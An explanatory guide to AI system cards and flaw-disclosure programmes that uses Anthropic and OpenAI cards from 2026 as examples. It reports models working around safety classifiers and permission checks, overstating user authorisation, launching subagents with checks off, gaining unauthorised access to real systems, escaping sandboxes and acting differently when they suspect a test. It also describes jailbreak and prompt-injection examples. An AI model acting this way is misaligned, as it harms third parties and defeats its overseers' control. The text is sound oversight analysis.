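# System Cards and Vulnerability Disclosure Programmes for Hosted AI Models

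## What are system cards and disclosure programmes, and why do hosted models need them?

A system card is a document in which the vendor of an AI model reports how it tested the model, what risks it found and on what grounds it released the model. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a published channel and set of rules for outsiders to report flaws to the vendor. Here, a flaw is any behaviour outside the system's intended design, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

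System cards and disclosure programmes matter most for hosted models. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its vendor or a cloud company, and customers use it through an app or an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). The vendor is the company that offers the model, and is usually the one that trained it. Customers have no copy of a hosted model, whereas a firm that downloads a model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its output) has a copy that stays the same and that it can test for as long as it likes.

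### What the customer can and cannot see

The customer sees what goes in, what comes out, a model name and a price. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, the company set the price at $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million of output, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The name identifies less than one might expect. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. (A safeguard is any measure that stops harmful use, from training the model to refuse to limiting who gets access.)

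The vendor of a hosted model keeps the weights and most of the information about how they were produced. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Vendors have not become much more open since. In June 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the training data only in general terms, as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

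Hosted models have further layers between the customer and the weights. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists them for an image generator. ChatGPT, which passes requests to the generator, may refuse. Classifiers, which are smaller models that sort content into permitted and forbidden, screen the incoming text, and blocklists catch particular words. ChatGPT then rewrites the request, removing the names of public figures among other changes. Another set of classifiers checks the finished picture and may withhold it. A user who dislikes the result cannot tell which layer was responsible. OpenAI noted that its invited testers could get different results through the API and ChatGPT because the two sometimes had different safeguards.

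A layer can also change which model answers a request. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request in a restricted area such as cybersecurity, Anthropic's own apps send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a coded reason.

For a short time in June 2026, users got no notice when one safeguard was applied. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the original card for Fable 5 on requests for help in building frontier language models. The model would still answer these requests itself, but changes to the prompt or to its internal workings would make its help less effective, and these measures would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly, and by 11 June, two days after publishing the card, the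 company had changed the safeguard to a switch to an Opus model and revised the card to match.

A customer would have had great difficulty finding this by testing, because slightly worse answers to three requests in ten thousand look like ordinary variation. The public found out because Anthropic had put it in the system card, which makes this one of the best recent examples of why system cards are useful. It also shows that customers depended on the vendor's willingness to disclose the problem.

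### From model cards to system cards

The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019. Commercial face recognition systems had been found to make more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the products were in use. To address this kind of failure, the paper proposed a record of one to two pages for each released model. The record would give the maker, the date and version, the intended uses, the uses to avoid, and test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type and by combinations of those groups. The paper included two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments.

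Mitchell and colleagues conceded that the training data information they asked for in the template "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary techniques. The template's only feedback channel was a line, among the basic facts about the model, for where to send questions or comments.

A model card describes a model on its own, but people often encounter models as part of a larger system. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend pleasant ones in another. Meta's first system card, published that February, covered how Instagram ranks the posts in a feed. The company later issued 22 such cards for the recommender systems of Facebook and Instagram, written so that ordinary users could follow them. These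 cards have little to do with safety testing, but a reader who searches for "system card" today may still find one.

OpenAI helped shape present practice. In April 2022, it opened its image generator, DALL·E 2, to a limited number of trusted users (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). With the preview, it released a document on "Risks and Limitations", which it later linked to as a system card. The document's concerns went well beyond error rates. A news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, quotes its warning that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology.

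OpenAI published its *GPT-4 System Card* a year later. A footnote explains that "system" covers the usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. More than fifty outside experts had probed the model, and the card compares an early version, with minimal safety measures, to the version at launch. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4*, put the card's length at 60 pages. In the same release, OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the model. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted information about both risk and construction on one sheet. In 2023 the public got much more about risk and much less about construction, and vendors of hosted models have largely followed the same practice since.

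System cards have since grown longer. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages by Willison's count. Anthropic's November card, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers topics ranging from biological weapons and cyberattacks to honesty and the model's own welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page with a public change log, whose first entry is dated six days after publication. Because a card can change after it is published, customers who rely on one would do well to keep a dated copy.

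Model documentation has no common format. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section titles, with usage information alone appearing under 97 labels. They also say that developers rarely update the documentation when they change a model. Outdated documentation is the more serious problem for hosted models, because customers cannot compare the old weights with the new.

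### Four documents that are easy to confuse

System cards are one of several related types of document, and vendors use the names loosely. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls the same text of more than 200 pages a "model card" in one paragraph and a "system card" in the next. The types differ in what they cover and how often they appear.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears |
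|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model: intended uses, test results, limits | With the model |
| System card | A model as deployed, with its safeguards, safety tests and the reasons for release | With a major release |
| Safety framework | The vendor's standing policy: which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards each one triggers | Once, with later revisions |
| Risk report | The overall risk from all the vendor's models and safeguards taken together | Periodically |

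Anthropic publishes the last three, and its treatment of biological and chemical weapons shows how they fit together. Its Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework define a threshold at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic reported its tests, found it hard to be sure whether the model had crossed the threshold, and decided to treat it as if it had. That decision brought in protections including real-time classifiers, a bug bounty and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic referred readers to its latest Risk Report for why it thinks the remaining risk is low.

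Anthropic says a system card's purpose is to cover one new model and whether and how it changes the latest overall assessment. The company issued Risk Reports in February and August 2026, with system cards between and after them, including the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 in September. Someone who reads only the newest card will learn what has changed since the last report but may miss much of the argument behind that report.

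### Where disclosure programmes come from

The practice of reporting flaws comes from software security and is much older than the system card. In November 1988 a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. People could report security holes to the centre, which passed the reports to the companies able to fix them.

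Finders and vendors took longer to agree on what they owed each other. Some vendors did nothing about reports for months. Some finders lost patience and published everything at once, which put pressure on the vendor but also gave attackers a working method. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC adopted a default of 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in both Google's and other companies' software, adopted 90.

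Other parts of vulnerability disclosure developed separately. In 1995 Netscape ran an early bug bounty, a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports, offering rewards for bugs found in a test version of its web browser. In 1999 the non-profit MITRE launched CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a list that gives each known vulnerability a public identifier. Before then, two security products might have used different names for the same vulnerability, and customers could not easily tell whether a vendor's patch fixed the one in the news. Probing somebody else's system can breach computer-misuse law or the terms of service, so vendors offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within the vendor's rules.

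AI vendors have adopted these disclosure practices, but the practices do not fit their products well. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a longer paper, written with 32 co-authors, that argues for reform. Terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can, on a broad reading, forbid safety research. Many companies offer only an email address for reports. Bug bounties often cover only security flaws, which excludes problems such as a model giving dangerous medical advice in response to ordinary requests. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The incentives they describe are real, but their article is a call to action and does not measure the size of the problem.

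They also identified two ways in which AI flaws differ from most software bugs. A flaw in one model often turns up in similar models from other companies, so a finder may have to notify many vendors, and publishing after the first vendor fixes it can expose the others. A model may also misbehave on only some attempts, so Longpre and Appel wanted reports to include how often the bad output appears, along with the steps to reproduce it.

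### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Much of the argument about AI flaws concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card gives a mild example, in which a user who wants blood in a picture asks for "red liquid" because they expect the filters to block the word "blood". A jailbreak is universal if it works across many kinds of harmful request, and vendors worry far more about these than about a single phrasing that happens to work.

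Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email in which the sender has hidden a line of white text telling any AI that reads it to finish with a pancake recipe. If the injection works, the summary ends with the recipe, though the user did nothing wrong and may never see the hidden line. A recipe is harmless, but an assistant that can also send mail or spend money could follow a hidden instruction to do either.

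No vendor can promise that such attacks will fail. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its protections for GPT-4 were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". Three years later, Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, "though not impossible". A system card written at release cannot list attacks invented later, so a vendor that publishes one also needs a way for people to report new attacks they find.

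A customer of a hosted model cannot easily check whether the vendor's claims are true or whether the vendor acts on reports of flaws. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its June 2026 system card itself, with outside testers contributing some, and customers cannot repeat the tests that required versions of the model without safeguards. Customers can check whether installed software has been patched, but someone who reports a flaw in a hosted model can at best send the same prompt again. If the model now refuses, the vendor may have repaired the flaw properly or only blocked a phrase, or the refusal may be due to chance.

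## What does a system card contain, and how should each part be read?

Hardly any customer will read a system card of several hundred pages from end to end. Some parts bear directly on ordinary use, while others concern catastrophes that customers cannot influence. The card Anthropic published on 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good worked example, and the November card for version 5.2 follows much the same order. Going by its table of contents, the September card has 49 pages on alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers and users intend), 40 on capability benchmarks, 31 on catastrophic risks and 27 on the model's own welfare. It describes the training data in less than a page.

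### Which version of the model the results describe

Like the 5.2 pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable and looser ones on Mythos. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure what the model can do and Fable to measure what ordinary users will encounter, and it labelled which version each test used. For some of the biology tests, it instead used a "helpful-only" version of an earlier training snapshot, without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer will score badly however much it knows.

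Customers should check which model a result is labelled with before reacting to it. A high Mythos score on a hacking test does not mean Fable users can get the same help. The labels are not perfectly reliable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. Two days after publishing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the reported setting at which Fable did best on one benchmark.

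The training summary is quick to read and mostly lists broad categories of data. Anthropic names its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and says the crawler follows site owners' instructions and stays out of password-protected pages. Customers can use a few minor facts: the model's knowledge stops at June 2026, it produces only text, and its quality varies by language. Readers can't tell from this section whether the training data included a particular book. The section also changes little from card to card. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, found no meaningful difference between the 5.2 version and earlier ones.

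### Biological weapons, from test to decision

The findings in the section on catastrophic risks help determine which safeguards the vendor switches on in the product. Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1, described earlier, concerns known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 concerns new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

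For CB-1, Anthropic ran three sets of automated tests, each with a score it would consider notable. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the notable score of 0.80. On a multiple-choice virology test that includes images it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. For the third set, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. It met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, but even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires meeting them for all ten.

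Anthropic has doubts about some of these tests. It plans to drop the DNA test from future cards because a design can pass the automatic grading without being biologically viable. It had also just updated the image test. Mythos 5 beats Opus 5, another Claude model, by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new version, but lost to it by 0.56 to 0.59 on the old one. Since the update reversed the order of the two models, gaps of a few hundredths in other benchmark tables probably mean little too.

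Specialists in biology, chemistry and biosecurity also tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated that help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could supply. The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the help to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. A customer should treat these ratings as rough, because there were few raters and they disagreed widely.

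Anthropic has no formula that turns these results into a decision. It concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, that it was difficult to be fully confident, and that it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as it had with earlier models. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges without these qualifications that the model has CB-1 capabilities, so someone who reads only the summary will mistake a precautionary decision for a finding.

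Anthropic based this judgement partly on the protections already described for the June card: real-time classifiers, a bug bounty and security against theft of the weights. It also lists approval for users who need exemptions, threat intelligence and rapid-response options for jailbreaks. With these measures in place, it rates the remaining catastrophic risk in this category as "low, but still not negligible", though the test scores are not evidence that the safeguards work.

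Some of the evidence on CB-2 weighs against Anthropic's decision. In one exercise, teams of biologists with doctorates and experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan defences against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees with the organiser, Frontier Design Group, that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise in this scenario. That conclusion is fairly close to the wording of CB-2.

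Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model falls short, because testers repeatedly found that it offered few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that take expertise to catch. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The company holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", and it applied the same extra limits on research biology that it had chosen for Mythos 5. Those limits reduce the danger if the judgement is wrong, but they may also block some legitimate work by laboratories using Fable 5.1, which would then have to apply for wider access.

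These pages contain a warning that also applies to customers with no interest in weapons. Testers found that the model's first plans were optimistic and understated practical obstacles, though it readily revised them when challenged. Some of its figures for yield and dose were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic notes that the helpful-only version may show these faults more strongly, so the findings may not fully apply to Fable. Even so, a firm that uses the model for technical planning should have a specialist check the numbers.

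The rest of the section covers two autonomy threats. The first is a misaligned model with wide access to sensitive systems, which the alignment results address. The second, "Autonomy threat model 2", is AI that speeds up research so much that it threatens international security. To assess this threat in AI research, Anthropic asks whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, and whether the model comes close to replacing its researchers. In September it answered no to both questions.

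### Cybersecurity, harmful requests and agents

Anthropic reports results on four sets of cybersecurity tasks and calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the strongest models overall that it had released. Three weeks later, its card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the newer model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test listed. Such rankings are best read as applying only at the time the card was published.

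False positives, the harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake, matter more to most customers. Because the model is more capable, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work. The classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Any user may search source code for vulnerabilities. A security team can use this information to plan, but it will need to run its own typical requests to learn how often the classifiers block them.

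Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The value of that statement depends on how hard testers looked before release.

The part on harmful requests covers breaches of the usage policy, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Over longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. On Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt (text that an app's operator places before each conversation) improved the results. A company that builds its own product on the API writes its own system prompt, so it should not assume it will get the same improvement.

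Agents are models that take actions, such as running code or operating a browser, as well as answering questions. Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and browsing. On an outside benchmark of such attacks, Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far. This result compares Claude models with one another, and even the most robust can still fail. A customer whose agent will read incoming email needs to know how often attacks succeeded in the setting closest to its own, and needs a plan for handling attacks that succeed.

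Anthropic also tested whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people. A customer therefore can't tell from this result whether the model crossed the threshold.

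Readers have to consider helpfulness and refusal results together. Anthropic found that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but also refused malicious requests least often. A customer who saw only the first result would judge the model much too favourably.

### What the alignment results measure

Much of the alignment evidence comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour and monitoring of its use inside Anthropic before release. In the audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to go along with misuse and to accept claims of authority it could not verify. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

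Monitoring of internal use found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started subagents (AI agents that take on part of a job) with their permission checks turned off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

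That rate is negligible for somebody who asks a few questions a day. But a company whose agents produce a million completions a month could see nearly a hundred such cases a month at the top of the range, and the rate includes only cases that the monitoring caught. Such a company would be wise to enforce permissions in its own systems, where the model cannot switch them off.

The honesty findings matter for everyday products. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt instruction to say something false if it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but within the margin of error. On this evidence, a customer for whom a wrong answer is much worse than no answer might reasonably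 prefer Mythos 5.

### Why the risk rating went from "very low" to "low"

In its Opus 5 card, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. In the September card, it put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after a series of incidents in cybersecurity testing came to light.

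Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) outlines two incident reports. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A third party's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its own testing. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

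Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems in earlier system cards. The new information was that they could do damage outside a simulation. Customers have reason to take a reported behaviour seriously even when the vendor calls it rare or minor, especially if they plan to give the model access to live systems.

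After the September card, Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) that its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed some in which the model had internet access. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

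Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives the full argument for "low". The argument rests on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The September card contains some evidence against that claim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing side tasks undetected and controlling the content of its written reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but did not think it raised the risk above the August assessment.

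The argument has had limited outside scrutiny. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

"Low" is therefore Anthropic's judgement of a chain of reasoning, and the change of wording reflects a loss of confidence. The rating refers to catastrophic harm, so a customer who wants to know how often an agent will exceed its permissions should look at the monitoring results instead. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2.

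### When the model suspects a test

A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it than in use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it weakens most of the evidence in the alignment part of a system card. Agents are also becoming harder to monitor in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release testing that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

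Anthropic measured evaluation awareness for its November card, using a method described in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These shares leave out transcripts in which the model suspected a test but did not act on the suspicion.

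The 43% figure does not show the direction of the effect. The worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, which would make the audit results too flattering. According to cheema, Anthropic made a concerted effort to measure awareness and acknowledged that it reduces confidence in the results, but offered little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap, because knowing that 43% of the transcripts are affected does not tell a reader whether to adjust the other alignment scores by a little or a lot.

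The November results on sandboxes show the difficulty. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from everything outside it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. The model also scored higher than its predecessors on awareness of being tested, so part of the improvement could come from behaving more cautiously when it recognises a test. The awareness scores don't show how large that part is.

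A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected. A model that thinks real companies are part of an exercise has less reason to hold back. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August Risk Report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Evidence from real use, such as the 0.01% figure, probably suffers less from this problem than staged tests do. Customers can add to this evidence by logging what their own agents do.

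### Model welfare and capabilities

The welfare part concerns whether things might go well or badly for the model itself. Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, tested its preferences between tasks, and looked for signs of distress in training and use. It found that the model's welfare was broadly similar to that of its predecessors and that the model viewed its situation mildly positively. Mythos 5.1 most often raised the concern that its own reports might not be valid, since training may have taught it to answer positively. That possibility also limits what the interviews can show. This part matters little for most purchasing decisions. The only finding closely related to daily use is that the model's negative reactions in deployment came almost entirely from failed tasks.

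The benchmarks at the end are closer to ordinary product information. On agentic coding tests, Anthropic reports that the new model matches or exceeds Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes from its own tests. A small lead over a competitor may therefore reflect a difference in how the two companies ran the benchmark.

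### Mowshowitz's objections to the November card

Mowshowitz's most general complaint is that decisions about risk thresholds are "ultimately a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers rise moderately and then makes an overall judgement, which Mowshowitz thinks is usually a good one. The September card fits this description. Its automated tests for CB-1 have numerical pass marks, and the model passed two of the three sets, but Anthropic weighed those results with all the other evidence before concluding that the model might have crossed the threshold.

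A more specific objection is that outsiders cannot tell what result would have put a model over the CB-2 threshold. Passages Mowshowitz quotes from the November card describe an exercise with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the first scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the second 14 of 16, thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

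None of these passages gives a figure that would have changed the decision, and the September card defines CB-2 only in words. The objection is sound. Fixed thresholds can go out of date, as Anthropic's DNA and influence tests did, but the company could still state in advance what kind of result would change its mind, and revise that when a test becomes outdated.

Mowshowitz also doubts that this way of testing would detect a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. One passage in the card supports that doubt. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic put down partly to the products and tools they used. A team with better tools might have got more out of the same model, so the exercise may understate the model's ability. Mowshowitz does not think this happened with Mythos 5.2, and agrees with the decision on CB-2.

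The sharpest disagreement is over AI research. Mowshowitz objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 does not trigger Autonomy threat model 2, under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. The evidence is a report by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3 times. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's remark that this was the company's first model release since the report.

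The estimate of 1.9 falls just short of the September threshold, which required a sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic's September decision also rested on its claim that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and an estimate of speed does not test that claim. The company can therefore defend its decision under the policy's literal wording. Yet the upper end of METR's range is well past the threshold, and in September Anthropic had described the whole threat model as "not applicable". With an estimate this close to the threshold, "uncertain" would be a fairer description. Anthropic allowed for such uncertainty with CB-1, where it treated a possible crossing as an actual one.

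### Full cards and update cards

A vendor that releases models every few weeks does not write a full card each time. OpenAI publishes its cards on its Deployment Safety Hub website, with a separate page for each section and a PDF of the whole card. The full card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, is the kind of document described so far. It covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, health, alignment and OpenAI's internal use of the model. Almost 30 pages concern how well people can monitor the model, and a chapter on dangerous capabilities follows.

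OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is an update card. OpenAI reran many of the routine safety tests on these two models, including those on harmful requests, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, false statements and deception. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The three documents include different sets of tests, as their section headings show.

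| Subject with its own heading | GPT-6 Astra card | October update, Sol and Luna | Addendum, GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, including from users under 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful requests to the model as an agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MentalHealthBench, a mental health test | No | Yes | Yes |
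| Temptation to exploit a planted weakness | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal use of the model | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI calls the Terra document an addendum to the Astra card, so readers should look in the Astra card for whatever the addendum leaves out. It is harder to tell which card the October update belongs to, because its title gives two models and a month but no parent card. A customer using Sol or Luna has to find that model's earlier documentation and should not assume that results for Astra apply.

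A customer can combine the documents by starting with the newest one for the exact model in use and taking every result in it. If a result is missing, the customer can take it from the most recent earlier document that has it, noting the date and the model the vendor tested. That result is evidence about an older version. It may well still hold after a minor update, but the customer is assuming so, and the assumption is weakest for behaviour that the update was meant to change.

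A new full card means customers no longer have to rely on older documents for the models it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has new assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer who stays on Luna or Terra still depends on the older chain of documents.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, but carries some judgements over from earlier models. It says it may skip the most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. For Opus 5, Anthropic based its argument largely on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had rated as very low in alignment risk. It said Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. Within about five weeks, Anthropic no longer used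 "very low" for its latest model. That change appeared in a later document, so a customer relying on the Opus 5 card they had saved in July would have missed it.

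## How do vendors' cards differ, and what do they leave out?

Vendors largely decide for themselves how long a card should be, which tests go into it and when to publish it. Their choices vary so much that even specialists have trouble comparing two models from their cards.

### How much each vendor publishes

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (September 2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom tried to fit the most useful parts of each release's documentation onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, or roughly 21,600 words per document. They report that the system cards alone average 30,700 words, so no more than 15 of the 22 documents can be system cards, and the model cards must be much shorter.

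Anthropic's documents were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest document, the card for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, still below the average for system cards.

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the online version of the collection, now has 28 entries from nine companies. The table gives the entries for six vendors. Its last column comes from Mamirov and colleagues, who reviewed the documentation of five leading models in late 2025.

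| Vendor | Entries | Newest entry | What the vendor's documentation stressed in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5: safety tests, including attacks by several outside groups; biological and cyber risk; deception |
| Anthropic | 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Claude 4.5: risks from agents, alignment, cyber tests, model welfare |
| Meta | 3 | Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | Llama 4: environmental footprint, safeguards, fine-tuning |
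| Google | 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Gemini 3: training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests |
| Mistral | 2 | Le Chaton Fat, June 2026 | Not among the five models |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Grok 4.1: refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risk, training data |

The number of entries only roughly indicates how much a vendor publishes. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate entries but share one system card, and the collection lacks the cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November.

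Some differences in emphasis come from the product. Meta let people download Llama 4, and its documentation covered quantisation, which is storing the weights less precisely to save memory. This information helps people who run the model on their own machines, but customers of a hosted model don't choose how its weights are stored.

Other differences are harder to justify. Campsie and colleagues found that some vendors report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful, and that some write mostly about capabilities while others give more space to safety. They describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation of any kind.

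### Two cards from the same week

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies write long cards, so comparing these two shows how much vendors differ even when they disclose a lot.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 28,000 words | More than 200 pages |
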